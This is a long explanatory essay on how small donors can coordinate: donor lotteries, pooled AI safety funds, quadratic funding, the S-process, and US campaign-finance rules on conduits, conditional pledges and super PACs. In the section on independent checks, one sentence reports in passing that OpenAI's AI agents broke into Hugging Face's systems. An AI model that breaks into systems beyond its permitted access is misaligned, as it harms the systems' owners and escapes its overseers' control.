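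Another commenter doubted that most donors inspire many gifts by example, since few are as prominent as Kaufman. Kaufman answered that the example only has to be worth more than the improvement in research, which is a much lower standard. He may be right if winners act as he did when he had enough money to justify serious research. He did little of it and gave to the same places as before. But Christiano, who knew two winners well, thought both had made very different grants than they otherwise would have.

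### When the winner is wrong

A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* raised the possibility that many separate decisions might be better than one well-researched decision. When fifty donors decide separately, some of their small mistakes cancel out, while a lottery winner's mistake affects the whole pot. In the three-project example, the draw would pick one of A's supporters half the time. If that person sent all $60,000 to A, only A would start, as happened when everybody gave separately. The lottery's advantage is that the winner knows the total and has a reason to ask A how much it can use.

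Differences in donors' values cause a similar problem. If half the entrants care about insects and half about mental health, separate gifts would fund both, but a winner might fund only one. Over many draws the shares even out. In a field with few funders, though, a year without money can close an organisation, and support from the next year's winner won't reopen it.

*Alternatives to donor lotteries* lists other rules for pooling, including a vote among the donors. A commenter on *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* suggested that a small, randomly chosen committee could pick the charities by proportional voting. If five people each did a week of research, the expected cost per donor in the 50-person example would rise from $40 to $200, still half of the expected gain. But Christiano has argued that a randomly chosen decision-maker can be better than a committee, because some useful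 grants look reasonable only to one well-informed person.

### Could a fund do the same job?

*Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* argues for giving to EA Funds instead, because it picks its managers for their skill and lets them build on each year's work, while a lottery picks someone at random and starts again the next year. It argues that a lottery winner probably could not beat a professional after 40 hours of research. Spending 500 hours over a few months might be enough, but that is a lot of time for a pot of $100,000 to $200,000. At the example's rate of $2,000 for 40 hours, 500 hours would cost $25,000, so the research would have to improve a $100,000 grant by 25% to cover its cost.

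A reader replied that winners who doubt their own judgement can give the pot to a fund. The author had seen no evidence that winners do this and suspected that many overrate themselves. Rheingans-Yoo considered giving to a fund, but found the funds' recent grants as hard to judge as the organisations themselves.

Choosing among funds may be a better use of a winner's time than choosing among projects. Telleen-Lawton and Rheingans-Yoo both struggled to find good projects that professionals had missed, and both did best when speed mattered more than expertise. Checking a fund takes less work, and small donors have no good reason to each do it separately. If the winner of the 50-person lottery spent 40 hours on it, that would average 48 minutes per entrant.

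## When should small donors follow a fund, a shared list or a formula?

Donors who don't want to decide alone, or risk having to direct $100,000 after winning a donor lottery, can still coordinate. They can give to a pooled fund and let its grantmakers choose, or pick projects themselves from a shared list that shows how much each has raised. A formula can also divide the money based on donors' gifts or experts' estimates. None of these methods refunds donors if too few people join, so the benefit has to come from directing money to better projects.

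### Handing the choice to a fund

A fund can correct other donors' mistakes even if only some donors give to it. In the three-project example, suppose 200 of the 600 supporters give to a fund and the other 400 divide as before. A gets $20,000 directly, B gets $12,000 and C gets $8,000. The fund has $20,000, exactly enough to fill the gaps at B and C, so all three projects start. If only 100 people use the fund, A gets $5,000 more than it needs, and the fund's $10,000 can fill the gap at B or C but not both.

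The calculation assumes that the fund gives last, knows what each project has raised, and thinks all three deserve support. A fund that gives this way also creates displacement, just as a large funder does by promising to fill the gaps.

Donors must also trust the grantmakers. Luca Corazzini, Christopher Cotton and Tommaso Reggiani tested this in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods* (2020), using a laboratory game like the Bologna one, except that members could give to the projects directly or through an intermediary. When the rules required the intermediary to pass donations on to projects that benefited the group, more projects succeeded and members earned more. Without that requirement, members gave less and fewer projects succeeded than when there was no intermediary.

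Charitable funds make a weaker commitment by publishing a scope. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid mainly for work on AI risk, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, an average of about $42,000. Its grants went to individuals and new projects that most small donors would never have heard of. Two of its reports, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, and by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, show how quickly its position changed:

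| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money recommended | $13.0 million | $6.3 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The median applicant in the earlier period waited 29 days for an answer. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money became scarcer after FTX collapsed. The fund raised its standard to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly 40% of the grants that met the new standard. A gift that summer would have paid for projects that the fund's managers had already checked and wanted to support, so small donors could know more clearly than usual what their money would do.

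The fund closed in August 2026, and its outgoing head, Caleb Parikh, explains why in *Closing the LTFF*. The managers worked on grants part-time and thought they could do more good in their other jobs. Many of the grants Parikh liked best, such as payments to individuals and companies, were legally awkward for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he came to consider fewer of them. The managers felt bound by what donors had intended, so they planned to send up to three quarters of the remaining balance through a process they would take part in, and use the rest to start a successor.

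They chose not to pass on the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team and starts with about $1 million. It typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the charity relied on the old fund for its recommendations but has not yet evaluated the new one, although it generally thinks pooled funds are the best way to support work on global catastrophic risks. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the new fund by them. Until then, donors would be relying on the team's previous work, so those in no hurry could wait for the first report.

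### Shared lists and the Giving Tuesday match

With a shared list, each donor decides where their money goes. If the 600 supporters give one at a time, can see the running totals, and move to their next choice when a project is full, all three projects start without a second round of fundraising. But everyone must be willing to fund their second or third choice, and early totals can mislead them. After the first 100 gifts, C has about $2,000, and a donor who doubts that it will reach $20,000 may give up on it. In the Purdue experiment on refund bonuses, everyone could see the running totals, yet fewer than half the projects that offered only a refund succeeded.

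For several years, volunteers from the effective altruism movement coordinated donors this way to get matching money from Facebook. On Giving Tuesday, the charity appeal held after Thanksgiving, Facebook matched donations made through its site until a fixed sum ran out. In 2018 and 2019 that sum was $7 million, and it ran out within seconds of the 8 a.m. start, New York time. Facebook also limited how much it would match for each donor and each charity. The volunteers collected donors' plans in advance, warned them when a charity was likely to reach its limit, and published instructions for having the payment form ready when matching began.

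Their donors won about $50,000 in matching money in 2017, $470,000 in 2018, $560,000 in 2019 and $400,000 in 2020. The list worked because the group agreed on what it wanted, the limits were public, and a donor whose first choice was full lost little by switching. The totals were forecasts because nobody could have read a live count in those few seconds.

The project ended when Facebook changed the terms. In 2020 it matched only the first $2 million in full and the rest at ten cents on the dollar. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, switched to matching small new monthly donations. Speed then mattered much less and large gifts earned almost nothing extra, so coordinating was no longer worth the effort.

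Winning the match added little to charity as a whole, because other donors would have claimed Facebook's $7 million anyway. The volunteers gained money for the charities they preferred at the expense of charities with slower donors. By contrast, when donors use a list to move A's surplus to B and C, two more projects start and A loses nothing useful.

### A formula that counts supporters

Quadratic funding needs a matching pool from a large donor and a rule for sharing it out. The rule comes from Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, who set it out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). If a project's supporters give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, it receives

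F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the pool pays the difference between F and what the supporters gave. A hundred gifts of $1 produce (100 × 1)², or $10,000, of which the pool pays $9,900. One gift of $100 produces (√100)², or $100, and the pool adds nothing.

The formula counters free-riding. Suppose each of those 100 supporters gets one cent of benefit from every dollar the project spends. Without a match, no self-interested supporter would give a dollar to get back a cent. Under the formula, one supporter who gives slightly more than $1 raises the project's total by about 100 times the extra amount. Each extra dollar is then worth about a dollar to the giver, so even self-interested supporters have a reason to consider the benefit to all 100 people. But the formula doesn't help donors who hold back only because they expect nobody else to contribute, like some residents in Tabarrok's dike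 example.

In practice the pool is limited, and organisers scale all the matches down to fit. In the three-project example, suppose a large donor puts up $10,000, just enough to fill the gaps at B and C:

| Project | Donors' gifts | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $6,586 | $36,586 |
| B | $18,000 | $2,366 | $20,366 |
| C | $12,000 | $1,048 | $13,048 |

B just reaches its threshold, but C doesn't, and two thirds of the match goes to A, which already had too much. When all gifts are the same size, each project's match is roughly proportional to the square of its number of supporters. A has two and a half times as many supporters as C, so it gets about six times the match. To get C to $20,000 this way, the large donor would have to provide about $76,000.

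The formula measures breadth of support but doesn't account for how much more money a project needs. It also assumes that each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before, but a project with a $20,000 threshold gains nothing from the first $19,999. Organisers could stop matching a project once it is fully funded, but its allocation would then depend on an estimate of how much it can use instead of on the formula.

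Fake accounts are another problem. Someone who opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each turns $100 into $10,000 for their own project. When the pool is fixed, the extra money comes out of honest projects' matches. Friends who agree to back one another's projects can also inflate their matches without breaking any rule. Gitcoin, which uses quadratic funding to support open-source software, has asked donors for evidence of identity and reduced the match for accounts that tend to give to the same projects. That reduction also penalises real communities whose members happen to favour the same projects.

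A funder who wants to learn which projects many people care about, such as local groups or public courses, could still use a small quadratic funding round. The number of supporters is much less informative about a technical research project that only a few dozen people can judge.

### Sending each dollar where it adds most

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", to advise Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety. Each expert adviser, called a recommender, draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received nothing, $50,000, $100,000 and so on. An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns at allocating a little money wherever their own curve is highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). As a project receives more money, its curve falls, and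 later money goes to other projects. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.

Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, share the $60,000 in the three-project example. Ann ranks A first, Ben ranks B first, and both rank C last. They take turns allocating money until Ann has fully funded A and Ben has fully funded B. Each then spends their remaining $10,000 on C, so all three projects start.

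If Ann and Ben had only $50,000, C would get $10,000 and couldn't start. C's first dollar does no good until C reaches its threshold, so an accurate curve would begin at zero and the algorithm would never fund C. Recommenders therefore have to spread the value of reaching the threshold over all the dollars needed to reach it, and somebody has to check the final list for projects that fell short. The fund's process lets Tallinn make such adjustments at the end.

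The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve recommenders directed $34.3 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had estimated. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from others.

Recommenders have little time for each project. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four rounds, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 round still had more than 200 applications after a first filter. The fund expects recommenders to spend 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has often spent much longer and still felt short of time. He thinks the process is under strain but still broadly supports it.

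The new platform Lightcone Commons uses the same basic process for several funders at once. Its founder, Habryka (2026), explains in *Lightcone Commons* that when two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount they both want it to get in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. Suppose one has $300,000 and wants the project to get $100,000, while the other has $100,000 and wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000, paying $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

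Because the rule sets each funder's share, a funder gains less by staying quiet and hoping someone else will pay, as Alice and Bob do in the giver's dilemma. Anyone who changes their budget or ranking can immediately see how the others' shares change, and the round closes only when everyone approves. Funders can still manipulate the process by understating how much they like a popular project, though Mowshowitz thinks this would be obvious to the others.

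Small donors can't join the platform directly, because it is open only to people who give away at least $100,000 a year. They can take part by giving to a participating fund, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which put about $2 million into the first round. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute about the same amount, and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who won the first donor lottery, planned to add about $200,000. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others put in $10 million, which is an assurance contract. The platform adds a 5% fee to each grant, of which 2% goes to the evaluators.

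A small donor can also use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations. The size of a grant is a poor guide to where to give next, because the group that got the most has just received the money. If the fund's process works well, the next dollar does about as much good at one recipient as at another, so it matters less which one the donor picks. The best choice may then be a recipient with an unclaimed matching pledge.

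### One large funder or many small ones

The main argument for letting a few people decide where donations go is that they have better information. EA Funds argues that a fund hears about small projects that individuals never come across, learns from thousands of applications, and spreads the cost of checks and payments over many grants. Donors acting alone tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs their money. Longview advises large donors and also runs a pooled fund. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its appeal for that fund, says its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities within days. Pooling also prevents donors from funding the same project twice by accident, because one team makes the grants.

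Critics within AI safety object that when people with different ideas about what will help give to the same fund or follow the same advisers, their money ends up backing an average view. They want more donors who decide quickly, accept the risk of embarrassment, and support work that large funders avoid, such as public campaigns and lobbying. They also complain that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision.

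Some grantmakers share part of this criticism. Mowshowitz expects large regranting organisations to be cautious and to make correlated mistakes. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who built the S-process, calls the Survival and Flourishing Fund "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allows.

In 2025 the fund added a simulated recommender to its twelve real ones by averaging all their curves, and this simulated recommender directed $3.6 million. None of that money went to MIRI, the group behind the Washington march pledge, although three recommenders on a separate track gave it nearly $1.6 million. FAR.AI, a research group, got $676,000 from the average, about three quarters of its total. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because each recommender's choices depend on what the others have already funded, and MIRI may have received nothing from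 the average partly because it already had enough. Still, a fund run only on the average view could have made very different grants.

Whether independent judgement is an advantage depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose each of five funders has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If one funder decides for everybody, the project has a 40% chance of getting nothing. If all five decide independently, the chance that they all reject it is about 1%. Now suppose a project would do harm, for example by discrediting a campaign, and each funder has a 10% chance of missing this. A single funder would fund it 10% of the time, while the chance that at least one of five would is about 41%. The critics therefore have a stronger case when projects can at worst waste money, but a single careful funder is safer where one bad project can damage the rest.

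Real funders don't judge independently, because they read the same reports and know the same people. If the five funders made identical mistakes, having five instead of one would change nothing in either case.

Concentration also carries a financial risk. Coefficient Giving supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The fund wanted to become more independent, so in 2023 Coefficient Giving matched small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million.

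### AI safety money at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving still dominates AI safety funding. It has directed more than $8 billion across all its causes since 2014, and in September it was recruiting founders of ambitious new initiatives through *Project Tailwind*. Longview is the other main adviser, and it runs a pooled fund alongside its work with rich donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million across its 2026 rounds.

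Governments and AI companies also pay for research. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million from several governments, companies and philanthropies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI reports that the project's first round drew more than 800 applications and that it has announced 60 grantees.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much larger, but AI safety is only part of its work. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion over the following year for medical research, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. It gives no figure for resilience, the closest of these to safety. Some groups that test or criticise AI companies may also refuse the money to protect their independence.

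Anthropic could be the largest new source of funding. Its seven founders have made a voluntary, revocable pledge to give away 80% of their shares. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price when the company went public in November. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares, at up to three to one according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and nobody knows how much they will then give to AI safety.

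Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent checks on AI companies depend partly on wealth from those companies. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Coefficient's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. If AI companies' shares fall, much of the money for independent checks on them could disappear.

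Grantmakers disagree about how to prepare. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser sees a shortage of people to evaluate grants. Parikh doubts that hours of evaluation are the main constraint and would rather improve the field's ability to notice overlooked ideas and act on them. The Transformative AI Fund thinks the main shortage is of organisations that can spend money well. It wants to fund their early work now so that they can take the larger sums later.

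### What a small gift displaces

Because one funder is so much larger than the rest, a small donation to an established AI safety group will often displace some of that funder's money. The value lost depends on how much worse the funder's next-best grant is.

Suppose a donor gives $100 to a research group and thinks there is a 70% chance that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have given the group that $100. Suppose also that Coefficient's next-best grant does half as much good per dollar. The donor's gift then does as much expected good as adding $65 to the group's budget. Of that, $30 comes from the 30% chance that the gift adds to the budget, and $35 comes from the 70% chance that it frees money for the next-best grant.

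If a pooled fund could use the $100 on something 80% as good as the research group, the donor should prefer the fund unless the chance of displacement is below 40%. A donor can't measure these numbers, but can ask a group which funders it has applied to and what it would do without the money. A group that can name a job it would leave unfilled is a better prospect than one that expects a large grant next month.

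Displacement should be lower for projects that large funders don't consider. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a new group can run a pilot, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. A fund can collect that amount in 250 gifts of $100 far more easily than a founder can. Matching pledges can reverse displacement, since the small donor's gift brings in the large funder's money. But if Tallinn would give an unclaimed pledge to another AI safety group the next year, the match only moves money between groups.

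The gifts expected from Anthropic's staff make it harmful for small donors to wait in some cases and sensible in others. A well-known group that could use $100 in June will probably have richer donors by then, while a project that has to close in February can't wait for them. Large donors are also least likely to replace gifts that the law caps for each person, such as contributions to candidates, because billionaires have the same limit as everyone else.

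## What does US campaign-finance law let small donors do together?

In the two years before the November 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election. Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that the primary and the general election count separately, so one person could give the same candidate $7,000. Campaign staff call these capped, direct gifts hard money.

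The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces these limits in civil cases and adjusts most of them for inflation in odd-numbered years. Its chart, the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), gives separate limits for political action committees (PACs), which collect money from many people and pass it to candidates, and for parties:

| Recipient | Most that one person could give |
|---|---|
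| A candidate | $3,500 per election |
| An ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year |
| State and local party committees | $10,000 a year in total |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year |
| A super PAC | No limit |

The Supreme Court struck down the overall limit on a donor's contributions in 2014, so one person can now give $7,000 to each of 50 candidates.

Foreign nationals other than US permanent residents may not give to US candidates, parties or PACs. This excludes many AI safety supporters in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The limits don't apply to unpaid work, because volunteering for a candidate doesn't count as a contribution, according to the FEC's 2004 brochure *Contributions*.

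Federal law also forbids giving in another person's name. A donor who has reached the limit can't give a friend $3,500 to pass on, or repay the friend for making the contribution, and a friend who agrees to this also breaks the law. A swap, in which one person gives to a candidate and another repays them with a gift to their favourite charity, could raise the same problem. Campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of everyone who gives them more than $200 in a cycle, and the FEC publishes the reports online.

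States set their own campaign-finance rules for state races, which matters because several state legislatures have debated AI laws. Texas and Virginia, for example, don't limit how much an individual may give a candidate for governor.

### Pooled funds and lotteries

If 100 people each give $2,000 directly to the same candidate's primary campaign, the candidate gets $200,000. If they pool the money in a PAC, the PAC can give that candidate at most $5,000 for the primary, or $3,500 if it is too new or too small to qualify for the higher limit. It would need 39 other candidates to give away the remaining $195,000 at $5,000 each. A PAC can therefore spread hard money over many races but can't concentrate it on one.

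People who have already given a candidate the maximum can't give more through a PAC that they know will spend much of the money on that candidate, because under FEC rules the gift also counts towards their limit for the candidate.

A donor lottery works even worse. If the winner of the 50-person lottery gave the $100,000 to candidates, $98,000 of it would be other people's money given in the winner's name. The organiser could try forwarding each entrant's $2,000 in that entrant's own name to the candidate the winner chose. But when someone who handles the money also controls the choice of candidate, the FEC counts the contribution against that person's limit as well as the donor's. Entrants can lawfully each send $2,000 of their own to a candidate the winner recommends, if they agree with the choice, but they don't need a lottery to do that.

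### Earmarked gifts and shared lists

Donors who want their money to arrive together can use a conduit, an intermediary that collects gifts earmarked for a named candidate and forwards them. ActBlue, a registered PAC, does this for Democratic candidates on a very large scale, and WinRed does it for Republicans. A conduit must forward the money within ten days and tell the campaign who gave it. The gifts don't count against the conduit's own contribution limit unless it exercises "direction or control" over the choice of candidate (eCFR, *Earmarked contributions*).

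If an organiser collects $500 from each of 100 people for one candidate, all $50,000 is lawful when the contributors chose the candidate. If the organiser chose, the $50,000 also counts as the organiser's own gift and exceeds the limit by $46,500.

Corporations, unions, foreign nationals and super PACs can't act as conduits, according to the FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018). Donors who use a conduit also lose some privacy. A PAC that forwards gifts must report each one, whatever its size, so a $20 gift through ActBlue appears in a public filing with the donor's name, while a $20 gift made directly to the campaign usually doesn't.

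In 2014 the FEC also let a PAC offer donors a button that splits a gift evenly among several candidates. Such a button could help donors who would otherwise all choose the first name they see, but an even split doesn't account for how much money each candidate already has.

A shared list of recommended candidates avoids most of these rules because its writers never handle the money. Readers decide for themselves and give in their own names. The writers may have to register as a political committee if their main purpose is electing candidates and they raise or spend more than $1,000 a year on federal elections. A charity can't publish such a list.

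List-makers in politics have an advantage over those in AI safety research, because every campaign must publish its totals. Most candidates for Congress report quarterly, so the figures can be more than three months old. In the last weeks before an election, however, campaigns must report gifts of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. List-makers could use these reports to rank well-funded candidates lower. The reports don't show how much more money a campaign could use, which is harder to find out.

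### Gifts with conditions

An assurance contract for hard money would charge donors only if enough of them signed up. The FEC has not ruled on exactly that in its main opinions on conditional gifts, but it has approved several close relatives. In the FEC's *AO 2019-01* (2019), one of the advisory opinions it issues to people who ask whether a plan is lawful, it listed four requirements for an intermediary:

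1. The condition is objective, easy to check and outside the intermediary's control.
2. There is a fixed date by which it must be met.
3. If it isn't met, the intermediary refunds the money or sends it somewhere else lawful.
4. Donors know all this before they give.

Three plans that the FEC approved show how much room this leaves:

| Plan | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| It Starts Today, 2019 | A named organisation endorses the party's nominee by a set date | Money goes to a default recipient |
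| VoteDown PAC, 2024 | A challenger leads the incumbent's other opponents in polls and cash 90 days before the election | Money goes to a national party committee |
| Repledge, 2015 | Supporters of the rival candidate pledge less | The matched part goes to charity |

Each plan solves a different coordination problem. It Starts Today's plan resembles a shared list, except that donors commit their money before they know whom the organisation will endorse. The endorser would have to be an advocacy group or a PAC, because charities can't endorse candidates. VoteDown's plan, in the FEC's *AO 2023-11* (2024), holds donations until one challenger is ahead. Donors would otherwise scatter their gifts among several challengers, much as the students in Bologna scattered their tokens among four identical accounts. In *AO 2019-11* (2019), the FEC also approved a "draft fund" that collected money for a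 presidential candidate nobody had yet named.

Repledge's plan was meant to stop rival donors' contributions from cancelling out. In the example in the FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015), supporters of candidate X pledge $1,000 and supporters of Y pledge $700. Without the platform, both campaigns would spend the money and X would be $300 ahead. With it, $1,400 goes to charities the donors chose, X gets $300 and Y gets nothing, so X is still $300 ahead.

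The FEC decided that a pledge of this kind is only a conditional promise and becomes a contribution when the platform charges the donor. It also found that it didn't matter that the size of each gift depended on what other people pledged. This suggests that a platform could also lawfully wait to charge donors until enough of them had pledged, if it fixed the number and the deadline in advance. But the first requirement might be a problem, because a platform that recruits donors has some influence over whether it reaches the threshold.

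### The pledges against Senator Collins

In 2018 two Maine activist groups and the campaigner Ady Barkan used the fundraising site Crowdpac to press Susan Collins, a Republican senator from Maine, to vote against confirming Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court. People pledged money to whoever ran against her in 2020, and Crowdpac would charge them only if she voted yes. The Day's *Activists raise $1 million to defeat Maine senator* (2018) reported that pledges had passed $1 million by 11 September.

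Collins called the plan a bribe, and later "a classic quid pro quo". At least one ethics expert told the Washington Post that it might break federal bribery law, which forbids offering officials anything of value in exchange for a vote. On this view, a promise not to fund her opponent was very valuable to Collins.

The usual reply is that Collins stood to receive nothing, since the donors would keep their money if she voted no. Bangor Daily News' *Raising money for a Collins opponent is not a bribe* (2018) argued that bribery requires giving something to an official in return for an act. The Election Law Blog said the bribery charge had no legal merit. Donors also ordinarily support opponents because of how an incumbent voted, and the pledge differed mainly in announcing this support before the vote.

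But a clear line is hard to draw. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *When Are Quid Pro Quo Campaign Contributions Corrupt?* (2018) compared the pledges with a March 2017 offer from groups linked to the billionaire Koch brothers. The groups promised election support to Republican members of Congress who voted against a health-care bill. That offer looks closer to a bribe because the money would have helped the people casting the votes. Yet some people condemned one of the two plans and said nothing about the other.

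Crowdpac replied that the FEC had vetted its campaign, according to The Washington Times (2018). But in 2014 the FEC had approved Crowdpac's general business of processing gifts, and in 2019 it dismissed complaints that the company was really a Democratic political committee (*Factual and Legal Analysis*, 2019). Neither decision dealt with paying or withholding money over a vote.

Senator Susan Collins announced on 5 October 2018 that she would vote to confirm Kavanaugh. Within 24 hours, donors added more than $1 million to the fund for her future challenger, and the average gift was $28.40, according to The Intercept (2018). By July 2020, about 130,000 people had given over $4 million, according to Roll Call's *Kavanaugh-fueled bounty awaits challenger to Sen. Susan Collins* (2020).

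The money, $3.7 million after fees, then went to Sara Gideon, who won the Democratic primary that month. AP reported that her campaign had already raised $23 million. Gideon went on to raise $75.6 million, more than twice as much as Collins, and lost by almost nine points. Three weeks after the election her campaign still had $14.8 million, four times what the pledges had brought in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overstuffed Campaigns End Election With Plenty of Cash Leftovers*. Party strategists said the money wasn't wasted, because campaigns can use leftovers in later races.

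The pledge reached its target and its condition was met, but it didn't change the vote, and the money went to a campaign that had more than it could spend. The terms depended only on what Collins did, not on whether her opponent would need the money, which nobody could have known in 2018. Organisers could have added a second condition, such as a ceiling on what the opponent had already raised, and named another candidate to receive the money if that condition wasn't met. The FEC's four requirements seem to allow this.

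### Super PACs and parties

A super PAC can take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, and can spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. It can't give money to candidates, and it can't coordinate its advertising with them because the FEC treats coordinated spending as a contribution to the campaign. To decide whether an advertisement was coordinated, the FEC considers who paid for it, its content, and how far the campaign was involved in producing it.

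The required separation still lets super PACs and campaigns align some of their work. Campaigns may publish the messages they would like others to use, and super PACs may read them. In 2024 the FEC also advised a Texas group that it could consult campaigns about door-to-door canvassing, because the rule on advertisements doesn't cover it.

A dollar given to a super PAC usually buys less than a dollar given to a campaign. Broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, while outside groups pay the market price. Super PAC strategists also have to guess what the campaign needs.

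Until this year, parties could also spend only a fixed amount per race in coordination with their own candidates. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down those limits in *NRSC v. FEC*, a case that Republican party committees had brought with J.D. Vance, then a Senate candidate. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court held that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. It thought that the remaining limits on gifts to candidates, the earmarking rules and public disclosure were enough to stop donors from using a party to get round the gift limits.

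OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reports that lawyers for the Democratic Party had argued that the potential for corruption was obvious. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect parties to become more attractive to donors. They also expect more joint fundraising, in which a candidate and a party collect money at the same event, and think super PACs and advocacy groups will remain popular.

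For small donors, the ruling means that hard money is no longer the only money a campaign can help direct. A rich donor can give a national party committee $44,300 a year, or $88,600 over two years, and the party can now spend unlimited amounts in coordination with its candidates. But the donor can't choose which candidates benefit, because a gift earmarked for a particular candidate counts against the $3,500 limit. The parties' special right to coordinated spending covers only general elections, so direct gifts matter as much as before in primaries.

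### Charities and advocacy groups

US tax law divides nonprofits by what they may do in politics. Ordinary charities and most AI safety research groups are 501(c)(3) organisations, which can take tax-deductible gifts and do a limited amount of lobbying but may not support or oppose candidates. Under the test that many charities choose, a group can spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year and smaller shares of anything above that, to a maximum of $1 million a year.

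A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work isn't its main purpose. Gifts to it aren't deductible, and it usually doesn't have to name its donors.

These categories also determine which other funders can give. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts behind the donor lotteries, generally give only to 501(c)(3) groups. Private foundations can support a 501(c)(4), but only for nonpartisan work and with extra supervision of the grant, so most don't. Neither can give to a candidate.

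### An enforcer without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. It lost its quorum in spring 2025 and has had only two members, both Democrats, for most of the time since. It has a backlog of more than 300 cases, and nearly a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

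That may soon change. A Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC on 1 December, and Greenwood reported that the full Senate was expected to vote on 7 December and would probably confirm them. The FEC would then have exactly four members. It needs four votes to issue an opinion or open an investigation, so any one member could block either.

The law and older advisory opinions remain in force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC can enforce the law again once a quorum returns, and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. But since April 2025, anyone planning a new way to coordinate gifts has had no way to get an answer from the FEC about questions such as whether a threshold of donors satisfies the four requirements.

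### Why the number of donors matters

Together, these rules support an argument that has become popular among AI safety donors. A candidate who needs $1 million for a primary must raise it from at least 286 people, however rich some of them are. A small gift to a candidate also can't displace Coefficient Giving's money, whereas a small gift to a research group often does.

This implies that donors should divide the work according to the kind of money each can give. Foundations and donor-advised funds should pay for research and education. Individuals should pay for what foundations can't or won't support, first through hard money and then through 501(c)(4) groups. Supporters point out that the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, which they describe as the largest 501(c)(4) in the field, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI alone spent about $3 million. Much of the money expected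 from Anthropic's staff is already in donor-advised funds and can never go to a candidate. People who want less regulation of AI face the same limits and can use the same reasoning.

Contribution limits don't make small donations irreplaceable, though, because a rich supporter who can't give a campaign more than $3,500 can still pay for a super PAC's advertisements. Suppose a super PAC plans to spend $500,000 on a race, and small donors then give the campaign an extra $100,000. If the super PAC decides that the candidate is now safe and moves $60,000 to another race, the donations have added only $40,000 to total spending on the first race. Small donations can therefore displace super PAC spending, although campaign money is worth more than the advertising it replaces. They are hardest to replace in races that no super PAC has noticed.

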